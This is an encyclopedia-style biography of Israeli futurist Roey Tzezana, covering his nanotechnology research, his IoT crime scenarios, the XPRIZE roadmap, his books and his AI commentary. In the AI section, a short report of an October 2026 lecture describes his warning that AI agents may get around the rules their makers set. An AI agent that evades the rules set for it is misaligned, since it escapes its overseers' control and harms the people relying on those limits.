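# Roey Tzezana: Israeli futurist and Tel Aviv University researcher

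## Who is Roey Tzezana, and how did a nanotechnologist become a futures researcher?

Roey Tzezana (רועי צזנה) is an Israeli futures researcher, author and public lecturer. He completed a doctorate in nanotechnology at the Technion – Israel Institute of Technology, in Haifa. By about 2014 he was a research fellow at Tel Aviv University, where he studies how new technologies affect society. The Hebrew press calls him an *atidan*, or futurist.

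The latest dated evidence that Tzezana held a post is from 29 July 2026, when Hila Weissberg (2026) introduced him as a researcher of futures and AI at Tel Aviv University in *האם המקצוע שלכם ישרוד את המהפכה?* ("Will your profession survive the revolution?"), a podcast page of the business daily Globes. In October 2026, the Hebrew science site Hayadan published Avi Blizovsky's (2026) *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When artificial intelligence learns to get around the rules"), a report on one of Tzezana's lectures, about AI agents that get around the rules their makers set. The evidence for 2025 is weaker. *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, an undated speaker profile from the Jio Institute, an Indian university, places him at Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik Center, working on automated forecasting and on the use of generative AI to simulate geopolitical scenarios. The mention of generative AI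 suggests the profile dates from 2023 or later.

Futures studies is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, usually of technology and society. Foresight is its applied side, which helps an organisation or government prepare for several possible futures. Both differ somewhat from prediction, which commits to an outcome. If someone predicts that half of a city's taxis will drive themselves by 2035, anyone can check in 2035 whether that happened. A foresight team working for the same city would write several scenarios, perhaps one in which driverless taxis take over, another in which a bad accident leads to a ban, and a third in which they stay confined to a few wealthy districts. The team would then ask which road and licensing decisions make sense in all of them. The exercise can be useful even if none of the scenarios comes true, which also makes foresight hard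 to evaluate afterwards.

Tzezana works on both prediction and foresight. The forecasting systems in the Jio Institute's profile are tools for prediction. An earlier talk notice in Jewish Rhody, a Jewish community newspaper in Rhode Island, credits him with expertise in foresight and in wild cards, which are events that people consider unlikely but that would have a large effect if they happened.

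Most public information about Tzezana's career comes from short profiles on the websites of institutions and event organisers. He probably supplied the text of most of them. They tend to read like speaker introductions ("highly popular lecturer" is a typical phrase), the same wording appears in more than one place, and few are dated. Such profiles are reasonable evidence that he held a post at some time, but much weaker evidence of when it began or whether he still holds it. Thesis records and journal papers are more reliable for dates, and both exist for his scientific training.

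### Degrees from the Technion

Tzezana has an MSc and a PhD in nanotechnology from the Technion, according to Tel Aviv University's profile of him, *Dr. Roey Tzezana*. The profile also lists a BSc in biology, but its wording leaves unclear where he took it. The Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, gives the place and year as the Technion in 2005 in its own undated profile, also titled *Dr. Roey Tzezana*.

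The Technion's official list of graduate theses, *PhD and MSc Theses*, records Tzezana's PhD thesis as "Bio-Mimetic Interactive Scaffolds for Tissue Engineering" and his graduation year as 2012. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the degree to 2011. He may have finished the thesis in 2011 and graduated the next year. The Technion's date is preferable because it comes from the official record.

Tzezana's thesis was most likely supervised jointly by two Technion researchers, the mechanical engineer Eyal Zussman and the tissue engineer Shulamit Levenberg. The thesis appears on two Technion lists, neither of which names a supervisor. One consists mostly of work on engineered muscle, nerve and pancreatic tissue, and the other has many entries on polymer nanofibres, which Zussman studies. Zussman identifies Tzezana as a student of his group (Zussman, in *Curriculum Vitae*), and Levenberg is the last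 author on two of the papers Zussman and Tzezana wrote together.

Tel Aviv University's profile is the only source found so far for Tzezana's master's degree. Both lists include MSc theses, and some students appear twice, once for each degree, but neither list has a master's thesis by Tzezana. He could have written one under a different supervisor or followed a track that did not require one.

### Growing tissue on fibres spun over water

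The best-known paper from this laboratory work is "A Layered Ultra-Porous Scaffold for Tissue Engineering, Created via a Hydrospinning Method", which Tzezana, Zussman and Levenberg published in *Tissue Engineering Part C* in 2008. Tissue engineers try to grow replacement tissue by placing living cells on a porous scaffold that stands in for the extracellular matrix, the mesh of protein fibres around cells in the body. Nanofibres imitate that mesh well, but it is hard to make a nanofibre scaffold thick and open enough for cells to live inside it.

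*Role of polymeric nanocomposite for tissue engineering applications* describes electrospinning as the most widely used technique for making nanofibre scaffolds. A syringe holds a polymer solution under high voltage. The liquid at the tip stretches into a cone, and a charged jet shoots from the cone towards a grounded collector. The solvent evaporates on the way, leaving a mat of solid fibres from 10 nanometres to several micrometres in diameter.

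Hydrospinning collects the fibres on the surface of water instead of on a solid plate, and they form a thin layer. The experimenter stacks several such layers and then draws the water out with a vacuum. The polymer is poly(ε-caprolactone), or PCL, which stretches easily at room temperature.

Hasan, Sen and colleagues (2025) review ways to get cells into fibrous scaffolds in *Recent progress in polymeric ultrafine fibrous scaffolds for enabling cell infiltration*. They give the porosity of layered hydrospun PCL as up to 99%, with pores more than 100 micrometres in diameter. The method can produce a scaffold more than a centimetre thick in a reasonably short time.

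Hasan and colleagues favour a mechanical explanation for the difference water makes. Water pulls on the fibres, and the gaps between them widen because PCL is so ductile. They give electric charge a smaller part. Fibres on a solid collector keep their charge, so two neighbouring fibres repel an incoming fibre into the middle of the gap between them, which cuts the pore roughly in half. This does not happen on water because the fibres lose their charge at once. The thickness also has a mechanical cause, since the water pulls the layers apart as it drains.

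Cells need pores to enter the scaffold and survive inside it. On a dense mat they multiply only across the surface, and the core dies. Oxygen and nutrients have to reach the cells in the middle, and waste has to leave. In solid clumps of cells, death becomes a problem at a thickness of only one or two millimetres. Coarser fibres leave wider gaps but give cells less surface to cling to. Hydrospinning avoids much of that trade-off by spacing out fine fibres. Its pores fall within the range of about 40 to 400 micrometres that, according to Hasan and colleagues, helps blood vessels grow in and nutrients spread. But cells cannot bridge a very wide pore, and the matrix proteins they produce can escape through it.

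Tzezana then published two more papers with Zussman. The first, in 2010, was about the distribution of a drug in fibres with a core and a shell. The second, *Regulation of Stem Cell Differentiation by Control of Retinoic Acid Gradients* (2012), used the layered scaffold for a new purpose. In an embryo, substances called morphogens spread out from a source, and a cell's fate depends partly on how much reaches it. To build such a gradient artificially, Tzezana, Reznik and colleagues made PCL fibres that released retinoic acid at a set rate, stacked layers with different starting amounts of it, and ran liquid through the stack in a bioreactor.

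The team used a simple convection-diffusion model to check that a gradient would form. Convection is the transport of a dissolved substance by moving liquid, and diffusion is its spread from where it is more concentrated to where it is less. The model predicted a continuous gradient through the scaffold's thickness. The team then embedded mouse embryonal carcinoma cells, which come from a tumour and can still develop into other cell types, and found that differentiation in the various layers matched the model's predictions. They hoped the tool would help researchers simulate parts of an embryo's development in the laboratory.

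This is ordinary, competent experimental science, and specialists were still describing hydrospinning 17 years after the first paper. It shows that Tzezana had real research training in nanotechnology, but it is not evidence either way of whether he is good at thinking about the future of society, which is a separate skill and has to be tested differently.

### From the laboratory to Tel Aviv University

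Tzezana's reason for changing fields is undocumented, but the change was quick. The retinoic acid paper came out in May 2012, the year of his doctorate, and his first book, a Hebrew guide to the future, appeared towards the end of 2013. He must have been writing about the future very soon after finishing at the Technion, and quite possibly before.

Tzezana's background in nanotechnology may have made the move to futures research feasible, though it doesn't explain why he wanted to make it. Tel Aviv University describes his research as the identification and analysis of emerging and disruptive technologies and their impact on society, and nanotechnology was a standard example of an emerging technology in those years. The Lifeboat Foundation also calls him a graduate of Singularity University, a Californian organisation that runs courses on fast-moving technologies and, despite its name, is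 not a conventional university. Without a date for the course, it is unclear whether it prompted the move or came after it.

His first documented post in the new field was a fellowship at the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, a research centre at Tel Aviv University. The university's profile describes the 2013 book as recent, so the profile dates from around 2014. At that time he also lectured at the Technion and was academic manager of the course "Breakthrough Technologies" at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile, apparently from about the same period, he directed several courses about the future at both of those universities and for private organisations. It is unclear when the courses started and stopped, and there is no good reason to assume he still teaches them.

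It is unclear whether Tzezana is still a fellow. Tel Aviv University's *Fellows*, the Workshop's list, still includes him, with the old text word for word. Someone has edited the page since 2020, because another entry discusses the Abraham Accords, the agreements that Israel began signing with Arab states that year. His entry may have stayed because he remains a fellow, or only because nobody thought to remove it.

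By the mid-2010s he had a second affiliation. The Jewish Rhody notice for a talk on Saturday 14 November, a date that fits 2015, described him as having been on the staff of both the Ne'eman Workshop and the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, also at Tel Aviv University. It listed the university's Lahav management school among the organisations he had recently been lecturing and consulting for.

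Later profiles mention only the Blavatnik Center. *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, on the site of the Lifespan Research Institute, which promotes research on ageing, describes him as a futures studies researcher there while he also led research at XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions. This profile is also undated, but it mentions that he caught Pokémon in Antarctica, so it was almost certainly written after the phone game came out in the summer of 2016. The Jio Institute lists the XPRIZE job as a past position, so its profile is probably the later of the two. Weissberg's description of July 2026 names the university but no centre within it.

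Throughout, Tzezana appears as a fellow or a researcher, never with a faculty rank. A faculty member belongs to a department and is promoted through a series of grades, usually after formal review. Zussman, for example, became a lecturer at the Technion in 1994, a senior lecturer in 1996, an associate professor with tenure in 2002, and a full professor in 2012. A research fellowship ties a person to a centre or a project. It can be part-time or unpaid, can last a year or decades, and does not by itself bring tenure or a place in a department. The statement that Tzezana "lectures in the Technion" describes teaching and does not show that he held the grade of lecturer.

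The evidence therefore suggests that Tzezana has a long research affiliation with Tel Aviv University and has taught there and at two other Israeli universities, but it does not show that he has held a faculty appointment. The terms of the affiliation, including whether the university pays him, are not public. The Jio Institute and Globes both use some form of the phrase "AI researcher at Tel Aviv University", which is compatible with this kind of fellowship and should not be taken to mean a professorship or a post in computer science.

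## What have the foresight research and consulting produced?

Tzezana's main published contribution to futures studies is a project on how criminals and terrorists might exploit the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning internet-connected objects such as locks, cars and medical devices. The project led to two journal papers, *Scenarios for crime and terrorist attacks using the internet of things* (*European Journal of Futures Research*, 2016) and *High-probability and wild-card scenarios for future crimes and terror attacks* (*Foresight*, 2017). His applied work for companies and foundations is much less publicly documented.

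### A study of crimes that had not happened yet

Tel Aviv University's *Crime and IoT* sets out a plan to identify possible crimes before they became feasible, so that police and regulators had time to prepare. The university's Blavatnik Center, where Tzezana was a researcher, paid for the study. Experts would first list the features of a possible crime, including its perpetrator, its type, the technology it needs and the earliest date it could happen. They would then link technologies to the crimes they suited, and an algorithm would pick out the combinations with the most potential for damage, each of which would become a scenario. Finally, a workshop would turn the scenarios into policy advice, and a report would go to government offices, law-enforcement bodies and international organisations.

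The Israeli police's strategic planning department had agreed to collaborate as a stakeholder, but it is unclear what the police contributed or whether they changed anything afterwards. In the 2017 paper, Tzezana thanks the Blavatnik Center, the participants and several individuals, but not the police.

The 50 experts in the 2017 paper worked on the commercial platform of Wikistrat, a consultancy that brings analysts together online to work through geopolitical questions. Wikistrat executives helped design the research and manage the participants, and Tzezana discloses in the paper that he was a senior analyst in Wikistrat's community. Both he and the company stood to gain if the platform looked useful. This matters more for the paper's claim to offer a standardised method that others can use than for its scenarios, since he had no obvious reason to prefer one scenario to another. An outsider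 would be better placed to judge whether 50 people on Wikistrat do better than, say, ten security engineers in a room.

### How general morphological analysis works

The study used general morphological analysis, which splits a problem into components, lists the options for each, and examines their combinations. Tzezana's components were motives, methods and targets. Tzezana learned of this type of analysis from Tom Ritchey, who wrote a book about using it on "wicked problems", the planners' term for problems whose definition people cannot agree on.

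Suppose a group of experts lists 4 motives, 5 methods and 6 targets. Taking one option from each list gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations. Most people who try to imagine a future attack start from a famous past one. Working through the full table makes them consider less obvious cases too, such as a prankster who accidentally causes the kind of harm a terrorist would intend.

The experts have to cut the table down because 120 scenarios are too many to write. A common way is to check whether pairs of options are consistent. There are 4 × 5 + 4 × 6 + 5 × 6 = 74 pairs to check, which is fewer than 120. If a certain motive makes no sense with a certain method, that rules out six combinations, one for each target. Ruling out five such pairs would leave 90 combinations. The experts then rank the remaining combinations by impact and probability, and write up a few as scenarios, each with a person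 or group, a reason, a course of events and consequences.

Checking pairs saves more work as the problem grows. A fourth component with five options would raise the number of combinations to 600 but the number of pairs only to 149.

Tzezana's experts suggested the components, ranked them by importance, and then developed scenarios together. He credits the method with letting them examine unorthodox combinations, which produced the wild cards.

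A common alternative is to choose two big uncertainties, draw them as crossing axes, and write one scenario for each of the four quarters. *Exploring the future of land use and food security* rejected that approach for its global scenarios, citing the criticism that two axes can narrow the scope and give some factors too much weight. Johansen (2018), in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, recommends the morphological method as a structured way to keep scenarios consistent and relevant.

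*Medium-term consequences (5 years) of the Covid-19 crisis on work organization*, a French foresight study that used the method, lists the complaints that it takes a long time, needs specialists, and may lead people to choose black-and-white scenarios or the one they already think most likely. The table is also limited to what the experts put in it, so if none of them thinks of a particular method, none of the combinations will include it.

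### The hospital worm and WannaCry

The experts rated attacks on power plants, cyber wallets and personal assistants as high in both impact and probability. Their wild cards, which they rated high in impact but low in probability, included terrorism by environmentalist groups, accidental attacks by immature pranksters, and a worm (a malicious program that copies itself between computers) spreading through a critical but poorly secured facility such as a hospital. Tzezana concluded that the internet of things would have a "dramatic role" in crime and terrorism in the near future. The paper's summary of its findings gives no date, so that conclusion is hard to check.

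The hospital scenario soon had a real counterpart in WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world on 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment to release them. That October, Britain's National Audit Office reported that the attack had disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services. Some trusts had infected machines, while others had shut down systems as a precaution. Staff cancelled thousands of appointments. The infected organisations had been running versions of Windows that were out of support or lacked a security update.

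The manuscript number of Tzezana's paper suggests that he submitted it in November 2016, so the experts were not writing with hindsight. They were right about the type of event, and right that hospitals were vulnerable because they were essential and badly protected.

The match is much weaker on the IoT, the subject of the study. WannaCry mostly spread between ordinary Windows computers. It locked some medical equipment with Windows built in, including scanners, but hospitals would have been in serious trouble even if they had had no connected devices. The attackers also did not single out hospitals, and the worm reached many other kinds of organisation.

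Even a closer match would not validate the method on its own, because a study that produces many scenarios has many chances to be right about something. If it lists 20 unrelated wild cards, each with a 5% chance of happening within five years, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A single success would therefore be unsurprising even if the experts had no special insight. The idea was also less far-fetched than the term "wild card" suggests, because the Conficker worm had infected hundreds of computers at Sheffield hospitals in 2009.

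Counting WannaCry as a success is also odd, because the experts had rated the event improbable. If it happened within months, that is weak evidence that their probability was too low. They deserve some credit for thinking of it, but a fair test of how well they judged likelihood would need all of the scenarios, with a probability and a deadline for each.

### Why use expert scenarios at all?

The best argument for this kind of work is that sometimes no better method is available. An insurer can estimate the risk of car theft from years of claims. In 2016 nobody had a comparable record of crimes committed through connected locks or medical devices, and one could be compiled only after people had become victims. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2016), at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly used scenarios to look for issues that researchers and decision-makers would wish,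 a few years later, that people had noticed and acted on earlier.

Scenarios can also get experts to stop taking present arrangements for granted. *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* points to this advantage in its study of a robot swarm for a public cloakroom. Some decisions also don't need a precise probability. A hospital manager who reads about the worm might ask whether an infection in one department could reach all the others. If separating the networks is cheap, it may be worth doing whether the annual risk is 1% or 10%. If it is expensive, the manager needs an estimate of the risk, which the scenario does not provide.

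Agreement among 50 experts who develop scenarios together is also weaker evidence than agreement among 50 who work independently, because they influence each other. The results also depend on the question the experts are asked. *Emerging risks in the IoT ecosystem* used a questionnaire to collect risk scenarios from 19 IoT experts in early 2018 and found four themes: physical safety, crime and exploitation, loss of control, and social norms and structures. Tzezana, by contrast, asked about crime and terrorism, so his results cannot show whether those are the main dangers of the IoT.

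Tzezana's study is best read as a structured list of threats worth worrying about, because its "high probability" and "low probability" labels have no known accuracy as forecasts. Such a list is useful to a security agency, and he offered the full table of motives, methods and targets to anyone who asked for it.

Tzezana also planned a similar study of crimes that might be made possible by blockchains, shared digital ledgers best known as the basis of Bitcoin. The Cyber Resilience Laboratory's *Funded Research*, a list of projects at Tel Aviv University, includes the proposal and describes him as a research fellow at Brown University in the United States. He intended to survey and interview experts to build a framework for such crimes, then write scenarios and policy recommendations. It is unclear whether he published the results.

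### The longevity roadmap at XPRIZE

In February 2020, the prize foundation XPRIZE introduced Tzezana as its lead researcher on human longevity (Pastor, 2020). XPRIZE had recently released its Future of Longevity Impact Roadmap, a report and interactive website identifying 12 breakthroughs that could lengthen healthy life.

XPRIZE uses the term "impact roadmap" for a picture of a preferred future together with a plan for reaching it. *About the Future of Longevity Impact Roadmap* explains that the team analysed trends and new inventions, looked for problems unlikely to be solved if things carried on as usual, and constructed possible futures. It then identified the breakthroughs the preferred future would require. An online community of outside experts suggested innovations and checked the analysis, for rewards that included gift cards and trips to XPRIZE's laboratories.

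The IoT study took a similar approach, also combining scenarios with an online crowd. Nick Ottens, one of the Wikistrat executives whom Tzezana thanked in 2017, worked on both projects and managed the XPRIZE community.

Unlike most of Tzezana's applied work, the roadmap is demonstrably a finished product, but it is harder to establish how much of it was his. XPRIZE's account names the sponsor, the investor Sergey Young, but not Tzezana. Pastor's introduction shares whole phrases with the speaker profile on the Lifespan Research Institute's site, so it helps to date his role but does not really confirm it independently.

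XPRIZE intended to base some of its competitions on the breakthroughs. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) covered a new XPRIZE for extending health span, the years a person spends in good health. The foundation was due to choose ten finalists in July 2026 and a grand prize winner in 2030 (Mikhail, 2025). The competition fits the roadmap's aims, but no available source links it to the roadmap or to Tzezana's research.

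### Telepresence robots

Tzezana co-founded TeleBuddy, which operates telepresence robots that let a person see, speak and move around in a distant place. Pastor mentions the firm in 2020, but Tzezana was already using such a robot by October 2015, when Globes reported that he had bought one before a long stay in the United States so that he could keep lecturing in Israel. He called it Bob and dressed it in a shirt, tie and jacket because he had found that people warmed to it more when it wore clothes.

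Bob, made by the Californian company Double Robotics, had a self-balancing wheeled base, a pole and an iPad that showed the operator's face. It cost about $2,500 without the iPad. Tzezana had already given one remote lecture through it, in the Israeli city of Ra'anana, and had several more bookings. His partner, Slava Berger, was to drive the robot to events and charge it. When the Globes reporter first saw Bob, the Wi-Fi was too weak, and the robot froze with Tzezana's face on the screen.

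Globes does not use the name TeleBuddy, but Tzezana's arrangement with Berger looks like an early version of the same business. Their service used another company's machine, and the report shows that it worked at least once. TeleBuddy's customer and revenue figures do not appear to be public, so it is hard to say whether it became much more than a way for Tzezana to give his own lectures.

### Political and AI forecasting

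Tzezana has been involved in at least three efforts closer to prediction. He co-founded SimPolitix, a political forecasting project that existed by February 2020, when Pastor mentioned it. According to the Jio Institute's profile, he was later head of methodologies at SparkBeyond, an AI company that does strategic analysis and forecasting. The profile gives no dates for the job and does not describe any method he developed. It also mentions his more recent work on automated forecasting and AI simulations of geopolitics.

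None of the three has a forecasting record that is easy to find. One may exist in Hebrew or in clients' files, and companies often have good reasons to keep such work private. But without access to one, an outsider cannot tell whether the forecasts were any good.

This gap is more serious than it would be for the IoT scenarios, because there are well-established ways to score forecasts. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Governments also take forecasting accuracy seriously. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a tournament that the US government funded in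 2010, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability judgements about world events. The British government has since run its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar.

AI forecasters also need to be tested on events that began after their training ended, because a language model may have read about earlier events, making its "forecast" partly memory. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) does this by testing models on a conflict that began after their training. It also cites research from 2025 in which models that received new evidence revised their forecasts too little and inconsistently, a serious weakness in a system meant to work on its own. In a 2024 comparison, language models did much worse than expert human forecasters, but that result is too old to show how a system built in 2026 would do.

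A geopolitical simulation is harder to score than a forecast because one run produces a story, not a probability. Tzezana could get a probability by running the same simulation many times. If a ceasefire collapsed in 300 of 1,000 runs, the implied forecast would be 30%, and he could publish it with a deadline before anyone knew the outcome. Until he does something like this for many questions, the simulations are best treated as scenarios, which are useful for thinking through what might happen but have no known accuracy.

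## What do the books argue, and how does Tzezana reach the Israeli public?

Tzezana has written two books for general readers, both in Hebrew: *The Guide to the Future* (*המדריך לעתיד*, 2013) and *Rulers of the Future* (*השולטים בעתיד*, 2017). The speaker profile *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D* credits him with "several best-selling books", but the Jio Institute counts two. VIAF, an international catalogue that combines the records of national libraries, lists only these two in its entry *Tzezana, Roey*.

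### The Guide to the Future

Tzezana published the first book, subtitled "the technological revolutions that will change our lives", through crowdfunding in late 2013. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, it became a bestseller, went through three editions and was being translated into other languages.

The profile includes no sales figures. If the crowdfunding went as well as the profile suggests, a good number of people wanted the book before anyone had read it, which is evidence of his following rather than the book's quality. "Three editions" could mean three printings of the same text. VIAF lists an English title for the book, but this may only be a translation of the Hebrew title, so it doesn't establish that an English edition was published.

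Tzezana's predictions are even harder to find. The public descriptions of the book discuss its success but not its forecasts or their dates.

### Rulers of the Future

The second book's argument is better documented, thanks to a critical review by the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld in *From Bad to Worse, I Myself Would Say*. The book's Hebrew subtitle is "*hon-shilton*, technology, hope". *Hon-shilton*, literally "capital-government", is the usual Israeli term for overly close ties between big business and politicians.

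Tzezana begins by noting that sensors are getting smaller and cheaper. Governments and companies can put them in streets, cars, drones, clothes and even bodies to record almost anything that happens. They can keep the recordings forever and use AI to search them for patterns. Tzezana then asks who profits from this.

He calls states "leviathans", after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book on sovereign power. Rulers have gathered information about their subjects since the pharaohs, partly to prevent rebellion, and a state that knew nearly everything could become an extreme tyranny. The "sharks" are technology tycoons. They lack a state's legal powers but can use their data to learn what people want and to manipulate it. Tzezana considers an alliance between leviathans and sharks the real danger, and he thought in 2017 that it was fairly close.

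His remedy is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which follows rules written as software, typically on a blockchain, and has no head office. Tzezana's version would collect as much information about people as an authoritarian state would, but every member could see the information and the rules for using it. Members would insure and support one another, resolve conflicts and store documents, much faster and more cheaply than existing institutions do. Tzezana hopes this would thwart the leviathans and sharks and preserve democracy.

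Insurance shows why the proposal needs so much data. Suppose 1,000 cyclists each pay $20 a year into a shared fund, and software pays $500 for each stolen bicycle. The fund can cover 40 thefts. An ordinary insurer employs people to catch false claims, but the cyclists need another method, perhaps location records from the bicycles and a public score for each member's honesty. Everyone can then check that the payouts are fair, but can also see where the other members cycle.

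Van Creveld objects to this loss of privacy. He thinks having everybody publicly rate everybody else, on everything, all the time, would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve. Tzezana doesn't appear to have replied in public. He could answer that the surveillance is coming anyway, so it is better for everyone to see the data than only the powerful. The American writer David Brin made a similar case in *The Transparent Society* (1998). Van Creveld gives that answer some support, since he expects governments to override privacy laws if terrorism gets worse.

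But it doesn't deal with the imbalance of power. Although publishing the data would remove the state's secrecy, a state could also join an open network, or pay a member. It would have far more analysts than an ordinary member, and it could arrest people for what it found.

### What has happened since 2017

Van Creveld illustrated the danger with China's Social Credit System, which was due for completion in 2020. He wrote that it would give every citizen a score between 350 and 950, but no such national score appeared. That range comes from Sesame Credit, a private scoring service run by an affiliate of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The government's system developed mostly into blacklists, business regulation and local pilot schemes. Tzezana's broader fear has proved more accurate, as police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to select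 people for investigation.

His remedy has done less well, and one of its problems was visible before the book came out. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and took about a third of its money. Most users of the Ethereum blockchain, on which the fund ran, then agreed to rewrite the record and undo the theft. The episode showed that people still had to make a political decision when the software went wrong.

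DAOs spread afterwards, mainly as a way to run cryptocurrency projects. Members typically vote in proportion to the tokens they own. If 1,000 members have 10 tokens each and one investor has 15,000, the investor wins every vote. This is much more like a shareholders' meeting than a democracy. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) still described democracy in DAOs as a "quest". Van Creveld's summary of the book gives no deadline for Tzezana's proposal, so the proposal hasn't strictly failed, but nine years on, no DAO offers the range of services Tzezana described at a scale that would trouble a government or a large technology company.

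### The blog and the Hayadan articles

Tzezana has also written a great deal of short popular science. By around 2014 he was the main writer and editor of the Hebrew blog *Mada Acher* ("Another Science") and a columnist for the Technion's magazine, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Tel Aviv University says he has also written columns for other popular and scientific magazines.

Many of his more recent articles are on Hayadan, whose English edition spells his name "Roey Tsezana" or "Roy Tsezana". *Dr.Roey Tsezana archive* lists 25 articles dated between December 2022 and April 2024, 15 of them from the last four months of that period. About a third are mainly about AI. Others cover petunias that glow in the dark, milk protein made by bacteria, an American farmer who illegally cloned a giant sheep, and a gene therapy that let an 11-year-old boy hear for the first time.

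An article of 13 January 2024 shows how Tzezana typically moves from a laboratory result to its possible future uses. He describes tiny robots that researchers had made from human cells, which joined together largely by themselves and developed a way to move. In his summary, he adds that such robots may one day help to heal wounds, restore tissue and treat disease. The research was almost certainly the work on "anthrobots" that a team at Tufts University in Massachusetts had published a few weeks earlier. The team grew clusters of human windpipe cells that swim by beating the hairs on their surface, and found that the clusters helped a scratched layer of nerve cells in a dish to grow back together.

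To get from the dish to a patient, doctors would need to deliver enough clusters to the wound, keep them alive there, and show in animals and then in people that they healed it better than existing treatments. Tzezana knows this kind of problem first-hand from his doctorate on scaffolds for growing tissue. He is right to say "may", but his summary gives no date or probability, so it is not really a forecast.

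Tzezana took the opposite approach in an article on 31 January 2023, which began with a technology that was behind schedule. He wrote that driverless taxis were operating in some cities but were still far from replacing taxi drivers or winning a significant share of public transport, and that privately owned driverless cars were not yet worth discussing. He then asked what had gone wrong.

That was a fair description of early 2023, and later events have supported his caution about the timing but not general pessimism about the technology. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business in December 2024, after a serious accident the year before, while its rival Waymo passed 250,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2025. Articles like this are useful because futurists have an incentive to make new predictions and forget their old ones. It would be even more useful if Tzezana reviewed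 his own forecasts from 2013 in the same way.

He sometimes writes about fields in which he has worked. In December 2023 he covered XPRIZE's new $101 million competition on ageing. A later article about rejuvenating monkeys does identify him as a former XPRIZE researcher.

By July 2026, AI had become the topic of most articles in Hayadan's *futurology* list. Exceptions include articles on a gene-editing injection that cut "bad" cholesterol by up to 80% and on the success of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Most of the listed articles have no byline. Several carry illustrations that Tzezana made with AI tools, which suggests but doesn't prove that he wrote them.

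### Lectures and broadcasts

Live Forever Club's *Roey Tzezana*, a first-person profile last updated in September 2020, says Tzezana speaks to "hundreds of conference audiences" and appears often on television and radio. Jewish Rhody had used the same words in its notice for his Rhode Island talk, apparently in 2015, so the figure is at best rough, and nobody had updated it in five years. The profile lists his main interests as the future of education, work, biotechnology, crime and warfare.

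According to the Rhode Island notice, Tzezana had lectured or consulted for eBay, Intel, Microsoft and SanDisk, among other companies, and had advised many Israeli ministries, including the prime minister's office. The notice also quotes an interviewer from the forecasting company TechCast Global, who reported that he employed science fiction writers to turn trends into stories about a client's possible future. Such stories can make a trend easier to imagine and remember, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is, because people tend to find a detailed account convincing even though each added detail makes it less probable.

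Tzezana has also given a TEDx talk, "Be careful what you wish for", at an Israeli teachers' college. He discussed AI and jobs on Weissberg's podcast in July 2026 and at a Globes business conference on 1 December.

### Is the world getting better?

Tzezana's subject in Rhode Island was optimism. According to the notice, television, newspapers and social media are full of harsh predictions about famine, water shortages and dwindling energy, yet humanity's situation keeps improving "year after year and decade after decade". Tzezana was to present data to support this claim and describe the "optimistic and benevolent future" ahead.

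The notice doesn't include the data, but by the standard figures, about 9 in every 100 children born around 1990 died before the age of five, and by 2015 the figure was about 4. News coverage can easily miss a change like that because it reports the main events of each day, such as a famine or a bombing, and a slow fall in child deaths is never one of them. Someone who judged the state of the world from headlines alone would therefore be too gloomy.

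"Year after year" proved too strong. Covid-19 cut world life expectancy by almost two years between 2019 and 2021, although life expectancy has since recovered. More people were undernourished in 2024 than in 2015. These setbacks are compatible with improvement over decades, which is the more important part of the claim.

A bigger problem with inferring a benevolent future from past improvement is that trends are informative only about hazards that were present during the period the data cover. They can't tell us much about a new weapon, a new kind of pandemic or anything else without a history. Even a hazard that has existed for a while may not show up in the trend. Suppose a technology brings a 0.5% chance of global catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 70 years unharmed is 0.995⁷⁰, or about 70%, so most people living with that risk would see a long run of good decades. Over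 a century, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 39%.

Tzezana has not, as far as is known, answered this objection directly, but he seems to accept the point behind it. His research on wild cards was about rare events that a trend line leaves out, and *Rulers of the Future* describes how useful technologies could add up to tyranny. Blizovsky reports that in October 2026 he opened a lecture to the heads of Israeli technology companies by describing "desert kites", ancient stone hunting traps found in the deserts of the Middle East. The walls started too low to alarm the animals and gradually converged, and by the time the animals found the way blocked, it was too late to escape. Tzezana was talking about AI, in which each improvement looks limited and beneficial by itself. The image applies equally well to the optimistic lecture of 2015, because an animal halfway along the wall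 has also been safe at every step so far.

The two lectures don't have to contradict each other, since average living conditions can improve while the risk of a rare disaster grows. The 2015 data support the view that people have dealt with many serious problems and could deal with more, but not a promise that the future will be benevolent. By 2026 Tzezana was no longer presenting the future that way, at least on AI.

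## What does Tzezana say about AI, work and safety?

Tzezana has been enthusiastic about AI throughout, but his warnings have changed. Until at least January 2023, he told people to worry about who controls AI, not about AI itself. By October 2026, he was warning technology executives that AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction, may get around the rules people set for them. His message about work also changed, from urging people in 2022 to use AI to outdo their competitors to forecasting in 2026 that many high-tech workers would end up in blue-collar jobs.

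### "Superpowers" for the motivated

In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tzezana gave a talk called "The One Man Team" for SparkBeyond at a technology conference in New York. He told the audience that AI could give them "superpowers" if they had the drive to learn the tools and the courage to build them into their businesses. According to CTech's *You can be a super person with AI* (2022), he added that everyone else would fall behind, "because there is no place for mediocrity any longer".

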